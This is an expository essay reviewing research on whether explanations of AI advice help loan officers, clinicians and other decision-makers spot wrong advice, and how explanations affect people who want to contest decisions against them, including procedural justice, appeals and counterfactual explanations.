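People without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's advice about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. They were only 1.05 times as likely to switch when the advice was right as when it was wrong, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that the advice was correct.

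Suppose the AI is right in 60 of every 100 disagreements. These participants would accept its answer about 75 times, and it would be right in 46 of those cases, or 61%. If they had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 60%. At the switching rates for all participants, it would be 68%. The text was very effective at changing these participants' minds, but it barely helped them tell when the AI was right.

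These percentages come from only some of the 74 people who saw text explanations, so the exact figures could easily be different in a larger study. Spillner and colleagues present them as a description of the data, not as a result of their statistical model. The model does support the point about persuasion. Among participants without AI experience, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, though the margin of error was wide (2 to 22). Bar charts multiplied the odds by about 4.9, and highlights had no significant effect. Since the formats contained the same information, their different effects must have come from the presentation.

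Across all formats, wrong advice misled participants with AI experience 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without it. This may be only because experience made them more sceptical of AI advice in general, since they were also slightly less likely to switch when the AI was right (47.1% compared with 51.0%).

Many participants barely read the explanations. To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not. They were not careless about the task itself, since people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer. But the AI had agreed with everybody's first answer in the test case, and people generally spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation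 is therefore unlikely to help a loan officer notice a mistake that he and the model share, because he will probably skip the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues also found that the longer people took over their first answer, the less willing they were to change it. Asking officials to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice may therefore protect them from bad advice partly by making them more resistant to all advice, including good advice.

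Explanations written by language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they saw such explanations, but much of the increase came when its prediction was wrong. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. Their overall accuracy barely changed. The analysis was exploratory, but Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with highlighted words six years earlier.

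### Clinicians

Doctors might be expected to do better than crowd workers, who know little about the cases and have little reason to care. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each suggestion came alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both.

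The four versions made no significant difference to participants' accuracy averaged over all cases. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a saliency map, and 7 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants liked the written explanations best, and thought the model with saliency maps was considerably less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier.

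Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be correct about the X-ray without reflecting how the model reached its advice. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. People often recognized wrong advice when its explanation was poor, but were misled when the explanation was good. When the quality matched, combining text with a saliency map raised accuracy by about 6 points over no explanation.

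A hospital choosing a system could use this result by checking whether the explanations get worse when the diagnoses do. A doctor with a single X-ray can't check that, so if the explanation looks sound, she doesn't know whether the diagnosis is correct or this is one of the cases that fooled her colleagues.

Specialists may gain little from explanations for a different reason: the AI's prediction already helps them, which leaves little for an explanation to add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

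### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

The title of Vasconcelos and colleagues' paper says that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI, contrary to most of this research. They argue that ignoring explanations is often sensible. If an AI answers a question about a long passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question. People then either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked. Explanations should reduce overreliance only when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

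In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations were less likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced this overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Overreliance therefore depends partly on the circumstances in which people use the AI.

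Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Suppose the question is whether a maze has a way out. Finding a route may mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but if the AI draws a route, the reader only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Even this check can show that the maze has a way out, but not that it has none, because if the AI's route crosses a wall, there may be another that the AI missed.

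Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important for a single decision. If an AI draws a route through a maze, a person can check the route without knowing how the AI found it. A perfectly faithful list of weights, however, doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The same format can also work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise can't confirm that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

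Fok and Weld support the thesis with 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification. In 21 of these, including a task on financial lending, the pair did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but people did just as well without explanations. All 29 results fit the thesis, but this calls for some caution because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had come out.

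A later experiment gives the thesis a fairer test. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights from LIME. The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI:

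$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five professions (*a* = 0.2).

On easy biographies, people who saw explanations accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who didn't see them. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the explanations may even have increased overreliance. The trend was only just statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the biographies by difficulty and compared each group of participants with people's unaided answers, they found no significant differences between participants with and without explanations.

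The result fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since people who already know the answer can tell when an explanation supports the wrong one. But the thesis may offer little in practice, because people need advice most when they don't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest explanations would be useful for large volumes of easy decisions, such as the clear cases in content moderation, where a supervisor only has to catch obvious mistakes.

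In the two sets of experiments, explanations helped with difficult mazes but not with difficult biographies, because the tasks were difficult for different reasons. A large maze takes more effort, but it has a definite solution that anyone can check. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits two professions equally well.

A loan officer can read a borderline application in a few minutes and still not know whether the applicant will repay, and no explanation of the AI's prediction can settle the question. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers whose applications are identical and who get the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who follows the prediction both times relies on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelies in the other, although he could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance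 by whether the AI was more likely than the officer to be right, given the information available at the time.

An explanation can sometimes let the officer verify the data. If a clerk has left a zero off the applicant's income, a feature attribution that links the refusal to her income may prompt him to check her payslip, even if the attribution is only roughly faithful. But this check doesn't reveal errors in the forecast when the data is correct.

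### Explanations that point to evidence

If verification is what matters, explanations should help more when they point people to something they can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament with 16 AI systems. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, better than the AI systems alone. Teams switched answers appropriately 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question.

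The study also found that AI answers were more often right when the explanation was coherently reasoned and showed an understanding of the question. But players were more likely to accept an answer when the explanation contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. Of the leading features, only grounding in evidence predicted both whether an answer was right and whether players accepted it. A developer could presumably get more answers accepted by making a system quote the question more often, without improving its reasoning.

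There are two other reasons to be cautious about crediting explanations for the teams' success. Teams gave explanations as their reason for only 4.4% of the decisions in which they revised their answer with the AI's help. They cited agreement between AI systems for more than half of these decisions and their own knowledge for about a third. The researchers also did not vary the explanations experimentally, so the AI may simply have cited clues more often on questions where the right answer was easier to recognise.

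*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. It asked 208 people to imagine that they were publishing fact-checks. They saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. Everyone could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

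Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2. That ratio is much better than in the student-dropout experiment, although the option of doing more research makes the two hard to compare. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The ratio was 2.05 without explanations, 1.9 with explanations of the verdict and 2.2 with explanations of the certainty.

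The documents may account for the good result. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both for every claim, and participants mentioned them more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. Warren and colleagues can't tell how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Participants could open them without leaving the screen, which probably mattered, since earlier studies had found that only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

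Explanations may also have discouraged some people from reading the evidence. Only 55% to 57% opened all the documents when they had an explanation, compared with 83% when they had none. Similarly, a loan officer who is given a summary of an applicant's payslips and bank statements may be less likely to open the documents themselves.

### What the combined studies show

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools results from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who had AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation, whether feature attributions, counterfactual explanations or similar examples, made no significant difference.

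This small gain is not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Haag measured task performance, which also improves if an explanation merely persuades people to follow an AI that is usually right. A study has to report results separately for right and wrong advice to show which happened.

A meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. Explanations did not change this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined these studies to see whether participants had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which people found out the right answers as they went along.

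In studies with explanations but no such feedback, people with AI help did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Feedback seemed to make no difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that people can learn from experience which explanations to trust.

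This is plausible, and it is probably the most hopeful result for explanations in this research, but it is only a correlation. None of the 74 studies compared people who got feedback with people who did not, and only 24 of the 172 results for explanations came from conditions with feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each review whether they had been right, and explanations still did not help overall. In lending, such feedback is slow because a default may take years, and it never comes for refused applicants.

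### From the online task to the office

Most of these experiments paid participants small sums to make quick decisions about people the decisions would not affect. Zhang and colleagues' participants earned an extra penny for each correct answer. In the student-dropout experiment, half of the final choices took less than six seconds. Spillner and colleagues cite research in which results from artificial tasks did not predict how people behaved when making actual decisions with an AI's help.

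An official has more at stake, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. But with a large caseload, the time spent checking adds up. In the X-ray experiment, written explanations raised the average time per image from 36 to 43 seconds, which would add almost two hours over a thousand images. An official with a queue of applicants has a strong reason to skip anything that doesn't usually change the decision.

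Liability could make a loan officer either more careful or more deferential to the model. An officer who must answer for wrongful refusals might read the file more closely. But he might also follow the score so that he can blame the model, since he would have to defend his own judgment if he overrode it and the borrower defaulted. Experiments in which nobody has to defend a decision can't show which effect is stronger.

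The AI systems in these studies were also wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough mistakes to study. They erred in around 27% of cases in the dropout and biography experiments, 30% for the X-rays and 50% for the fact-checks. An official whose system errs in one case out of fifty would see long runs of correct advice. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, he would have less to gain from checking each case, and would probably be less alert when the system made a mistake.

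On the other hand, people in an office have time to learn how a system tends to behave. When their AI teammates disagreed, the trivia teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at the start and 75% of the time in later rounds. But they usually learned within minutes whether they had been right.

Explanations may also have little influence on office work of any kind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" and that organisations often generate and then discard them.

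A bank could use old loans whose outcomes it knows to test whether explanations help its loan officers catch a model's mistakes. It would show the officers the model's scores with and without explanations, and count how often they accept correct scores and how often they accept wrong ones. The test would cover only people who got a loan, because the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

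## How do explanations affect the people a decision goes against?

A loan applicant reads an explanation after the bank has refused her and must decide whether to accept or challenge the refusal, whereas a loan officer reads one before deciding whether to follow a score. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants discussing AI decisions about matters such as credit scores and job applications thought an explanation could lead someone either to challenge a decision or to accept it. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another thought that somebody who got an explanation "might realize that there is no reason for you to appeal".

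### An imagined court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. Some participants read how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation.

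Some real systems for courts produce similar explanations. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes ADELE, a system built for judges in Italy and Bulgaria that can predict how a case will end. It cannot explain a particular prediction, so its users get a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merits and also writes specific reasons for each result. Those reasons are self-explanations, so they have all the weaknesses of a chatbot's reasons for refusing a loan.

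Participants in the Dublin study answered on seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of text. But the middle of a seven-point scale is 4, so people who got an explanation were only just on the trusting side for cognitive trust and still on the distrustful side for affective trust. On average, they still leaned towards appealing. "Less distrustful" would describe them better than the press release's headline. These people hadn't lost anything themselves, and someone who had lost a home or custody of a child might react quite differently to the same text.

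Explaining how the AI works in general discouraged appeals almost as much as explaining the reasons for the outcome did (a difference of 0.13 points), even though a general explanation presumably contains nothing about the merits of a particular case.

### Why people accept decisions they lose

The Dublin researchers explain their results with procedural justice theory, which the social psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind did much to develop from the 1980s. According to the theory, people judge an authority by how it reached a decision and how it treated them, as well as by what they got. They will often accept a bad outcome if they think the authority reached it fairly. *Procedural Justice*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, lists the usual four elements: respect, trustworthy motives, neutrality and voice (a chance to tell one's side of the story).

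Lind and Tyler argued that people care about fair treatment partly because they take it as a sign that they are full members of the group the authority represents. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this idea in 1990 in an experiment where students received work targets. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was less fair than those who spoke beforehand did, but fairer than those who never spoke did. Opinions given afterwards could not have changed the target, so these students seem to have valued being heard for its own sake.

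In the Dublin study, respect was the strongest procedural justice factor and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand".

Researchers usually calculate such a share from two estimates. Suppose an explanation raises ratings of respect by 1.5 points, and each extra point of respect goes with 0.6 points of extra trust. Respect then accounts for 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points of trust. If trust rose by 1.4 points in total, that is 64% of the rise. The 1.5 can come from an experiment in which researchers decide who gets an explanation, but the 0.6 is only a correlation, because they don't assign people to feel respected. Someone who trusts the court for another reason may also rate it as more respectful.

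The questions a study asks also affect which factors it can link to trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to visual explanations and found that people's trust rose. It also asked how well people thought they understood the AI, and linked the rise in trust to this perceived understanding. The pilot study *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) fits the Dublin account better. People's ratings of the procedure's fairness correlated strongly with how trustworthy they found the decision-maker (0.78), but only weakly with how understandable they found the explanation (0.23, not statistically significant).

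In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people generally saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, though making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that an AI would let people have their say. People may therefore care more about getting the right result than the Dublin figures suggest.

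### Explained government decisions

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested two kinds of openness. Accessibility is whether outsiders can examine the algorithm, and explainability is whether people get understandable reasons for its result. In one of his two scenarios, the government refused a visa, a decision in which officials have little discretion. In the other, it suspected someone of welfare fraud, where officials have a lot of discretion.

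Explanations did more than accessibility to make the decision seem trustworthy. To some extent, they also increased trust in the human official, not just in the algorithm. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios, so a welfare office can't assume that what reassures visa applicants will reassure welfare claimants.

People's preference for explanations over access to the code is somewhat worrying if their trust is to be justified. Most visa applicants would learn nothing from the code themselves, but a university or a newspaper could use it to find out how often the algorithm makes mistakes. An explanation of one refusal does not show this.

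### Sound rulings and wrong ones

ResponseSource describes three versions of the Dublin scenario, which varied the explanation but kept the soundness of the ruling the same. Because no participant faced a worse system, the study can't show whether their trust was justified or mere deference.

The difference matters a great deal for appeals. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings against people each year, 200 of them wrong, and half of the losers appeal. Suppose also that the appeal judges correct every wrong ruling they see. The court then starts giving explanations, and the number of appeals falls by 30%. This could happen in two ways:

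| Explanations | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Discourage everyone equally | 280 | 70 | 350 | 130 |
| Discourage only people with sound rulings | 250 | 100 | 350 | 100 |

In the last row, the explanations have spared 150 people a hopeless appeal and harmed nobody. In the row above, 30 people with good cases have given up. The Dublin study measured average intention to appeal, which would be the same in both rows.

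An experiment that varied both the ruling and the explanation could show whether explanations help people judge a ruling or only calm them down. Half of the participants would read about a sound ruling, and half about a ruling based on a mistake they could recognise, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. Within each half, some would get no explanation, some an empty one and some a real one. With 859 people, each of the six groups would have about 143. The real explanation of the wrong ruling would have to mention the debt, because the debt drove the result. If real explanations reduced appeals against sound rulings much more than appeals against wrong ones, they would be helping people judge. If they reduced both equally, they would only be calming people down. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) is a partial precedent, since it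 varied both how accurate a classifier was and how faithful its explanations were.

A real court could use its own records to compare the share of appeals that succeed before and after it introduces explanations. In the example, that share starts at 20%. It stays there if the explanations discourage everyone equally, but rises to 29% if they discourage only people whose rulings were sound. The court would have to assume that nothing else had changed and that its appeal judges do not make the same mistakes as the AI.

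### Explanations with nothing in them

The proposed experiment needs a group with empty explanations because people may respond to getting a reason at all, whatever the reason is. The classic evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The percentages of people who agreed were:

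| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people act on habit when little is at stake and start to think when a request would inconvenience them.

A refused loan or a lost court case is surely closer to the large favour, so the famous result in the first row is weak evidence that empty explanations would pacify the people affected. The second row isn't strong evidence of the opposite. The difference between 10 of 24 people agreeing and 6 of 25 narrowly missed statistical significance, and one of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, found that people at photocopiers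 did pay attention to the content of a reason. They agreed less often when the reason was something the experimenter could control.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a diet app. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although she disliked salad. A third got no explanations, a third got real ones, and a third got "placebic" ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

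Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 given empty explanations and all 10 given real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but 4 people in each of the other groups did. The groups were tiny, and everyone had a background in IT. The empty explanation for the salad also included a promise of "the best result", a claim about quality that may have persuaded people by itself. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a company might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users".

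Later results are mixed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. People given plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that is right, an empty explanation may reassure people more when a judge signs it than when they think a machine wrote it.

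Shymanski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 189 people worked out the best age for various imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. During practice, one group got useful explanations of the right answers, another got empty ones and a third got none. In a test without help, people who had read useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none, yet people rated them as satisfying as the useful ones. These explanations taught people a task and did not justify a decision against them, but the result is probably still relevant to banks. A survey of how satisfied applicants are with their refusal letters may not reveal whether the letters contain anything useful.

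*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models standing in for human readers. Well-written explanations of energy forecasts did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they did raise the models' stated confidence. A control using text without content suggested that confidence rose simply because text was present. It is unclear how far this applies to people.

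### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying, because they had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism. The drop was much smaller when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts or procedures, so people were not just becoming more modest in general.

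Shymanski and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI. People who read explanations of individual outputs thought they understood the system, especially if they were not experts in the subject, but the explanations were not enough to understand it. Their confidence fell after a test of what they knew. In the diet-app experiment, 8 of the 10 people given empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with 6 of the 10 given real ones. Perhaps the real explanations made some people aware of how much they were missing.

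The loan applicant could test her understanding of the refusal letter by predicting whether the bank would have approved her if she had paid off one credit card. If she can't tell, she understands the decision less well than the letter led her to believe. But people don't normally test themselves this way, so they can easily go on believing they understand a decision until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

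Explanations can also make people trust an accurate model too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how often it was right. If an accurate credit model correctly refuses an applicant for reasons that seem odd, a letter that states those reasons faithfully might therefore prompt an appeal, and a vaguer letter would probably cause the bank less trouble.

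### Is it good if fewer people appeal?

An appeal takes time and money, so someone with a hopeless case is better off knowing that early. Explanations may also be worth giving even if they never correct a mistake. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two kinds of theory about why people should be able to contest decisions. One values contestation because it corrects errors, and the other because it respects people's dignity, either as rational agents or as members of a community. On the second view, a court that gives reasons treats the loser as someone who is owed an explanation. One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* was "100% okay with whatever result it is" as long as somebody explained the process. Courts also depend on losers accepting their rulings, and Chen and colleagues note that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

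However, a person can feel respected whether or not the decision was right. The students in the 1990 experiment felt more fairly treated after giving opinions that could not change anything. If explanations work mainly by making people feel respected, a courteous explanation could discourage appeals against wrong rulings about as much as appeals against sound ones. The psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in 2005 for similar reasons. Institutions also have a motive to discourage even the appeals they would lose, because every abandoned appeal saves them money.

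The argument from dignity supports true and informative explanations, but not soothing ones. A court that gives people an empty explanation so that they won't appeal is managing them, and they are mistaken if they feel respected. Even a sincere explanation can fail the people who most need it if it leaves out the information that would have shown them the decision was wrong.

Like Górski, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that decision subjects should be given justifications, which should include what the system is for and why the institution uses it. A short letter to the loan applicant could both justify the criterion and explain the decision: "We count missed payments because borrowers who miss them default more often, and our records show that you missed one in March." She may reasonably decide not to contest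 the decision if she did miss the payment, but if she paid on time, she will know which error to dispute.

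## Can a person use an explanation to contest a decision?

A refusal letter that cites a missed payment in March gives a loan applicant something specific to dispute, but most explanations give her less. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), Alice Huang and Thomas Grote ask how much a counterfactual explanation would help her. This kind of explanation seems promising because it is easy to produce and anyone can understand a sentence like "We would have approved the loan if you had earned £3,000 more."

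### Past decisions and future ones

Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which concerns the next decision rather than the past one, and from justification, which concerns the whole system. Developers and institutions have to justify a system, largely from its overall record, but a person who contests a decision has to find the fault in that decision herself.

An applicant who contests a bank's refusal doesn't have to prove that the bank was wrong. Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and their definition requires only enough to trigger a review, which means showing a serious possibility of error. This lower standard makes counterfactuals more useful. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a counterfactual that conflicts with common sense may show only that the model errs somewhere among similar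 applications, not necessarily on this one. That is a poor reason to reverse a refusal, but it may be enough to justify a review.

Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the model decides alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the officer may misuse a sound score from the model or make up for a bad one, so a faulty score does not necessarily make the refusal wrong. To contest the refusal, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score.

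### Cooperation and conflict

An applicant who seeks recourse treats the bank as a partner. She assumes that the refusal was sound and that the bank's advice reflects how its model works. If both are true, the advice is valuable. Huang and Grote cite an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that people can plan their lives only if they can find out, reasonably reliably, what they must do to get things like loans and jobs.

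Even honest advice can fail, because a counterfactual gives the changes needed but not how to make them, and it usually treats the inputs as independent. An applicant who finds a better-paid job will probably save more too, so advice that treats income and savings separately may set higher targets than she needs to meet. Advice can also go out of date because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many applicants act on the same recommendations and the bank then refits its model to the new data, the boundary between approval and refusal may move.

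Someone who contests a bank's decision assumes that the bank has made a mistake. The bank may not want her to find the mistake, since it could lose her trust or face a legal claim. Recourse advice, which tells her what to change to get a different decision, can therefore mislead her even when it is true. A letter advising her to cancel two credit cards implies that she is the one who needs to change, and she may cancel them without asking whether the model counted her age against her.

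Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that the trend towards recourse explanations has ethical costs. Huang and Grote take from them the worry that an institution can pick whichever counterfactuals serve its own interests. The institution has many explanations to choose from because, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note, each post-hoc method can explain the same decision differently.

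### Discrimination and the case of Kyle Behm

Huang and Grote discuss three kinds of faulty decision, without claiming that the list is complete. Their example of discrimination is a real case that Kate Vredenburgh describes in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no one had complained about his behaviour in the jobs he had held since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

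*Are workplace personality tests fair?* (Weber and Dwoskin, 2014) reports that Behm accused the supermarket chain Kroger and six other companies of discriminating against people with mental illness. It also quotes questions employers were asking applicants at the time. RadioShack, for instance, asked whether their mood could change many times in a day.

Nobody gave Behm a counterfactual explanation, but it is easy to imagine several that could all have been true:

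| If he had had... | Helps him next time? | Helps him contest the rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| another year of work experience | Yes | No |
| a higher score on the personality test | Hardly | Yes, with other evidence |
| a PhD | Hardly | No |

An employer that sent him the first would have given him sensible careers advice without telling him about the test. The two kinds of information overlap very little, because advice for next time has to concern things a person can change, and the traits an employer is not allowed to consider, such as race or age, are mostly fixed. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

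The counterfactual about the test would not have been enough by itself, because Behm would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little bearing on how well he could do the job. His work record helped with the second point, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might have had no such record. A counterfactual such as "if you had been white, we would have interviewed you" is stronger because it needs hardly any supporting evidence.

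Explanation programs usually look for the smallest change that reverses a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, for whom the smallest change is one more year of experience, although he would also have got the job if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the fact about race too, partly because there is no sensible way to measure whether a year of experience is a smaller change than a difference of race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is to give people the explanation that best helps them understand the decision, which Huang and Grote reject because it could also leave out the fact about race. Kenji's lack of experience might be the main reason for his rejection, and a letter that said so would help him understand the decision well, but he still wouldn't know that he would have got the job if he had been white.

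### Thirty-one combinations

To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test prohibited traits in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a Black woman's score is 8 points too low for an interview, and the model gives 5 points for being white and 5 for being a man. She would still fall short as a white woman or a Black man, but she would get an interview as a white man.

With five yes-or-no traits, there are 5 ways to change one of them, 10 to change two, 10 to change three, 5 to change four and 1 to change all five. That makes 31, or

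$$2^5 - 1 = 31$$

Each additional trait roughly doubles the number. Ten traits give 1,023 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

Huang and Grote conclude that the work of providing the counterfactuals grows exponentially. This seems manageable for five traits, since a computer can run a credit model 31 times almost instantly, and the bank could send the applicant only the combinations that changed the result. Deciding which traits to test is harder. If the bank has removed race from the inputs, changing an applicant's race cannot change the output, so the tests will show no effect of race. The model may still treat people differently by postcode, which Huang and Grote mention as a well-known stand-in for race in segregated areas. In Behm's case, a list of protected traits might have included disability, but the model's input was a test score.

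Finding no discrimination in one person's case is also little evidence that a model treats groups fairly. Conversely, a model can produce similar results for men and women overall and still reject a particular woman because of her sex.

### A pattern that does not fit the person

In the second kind of faulty decision, the model uses only acceptable information and is generally accurate, but it is wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from people's habits and basic medical history. It flags Yaojun as high risk, and the explanation is that it would not have flagged him if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his body tends to have too much iron.

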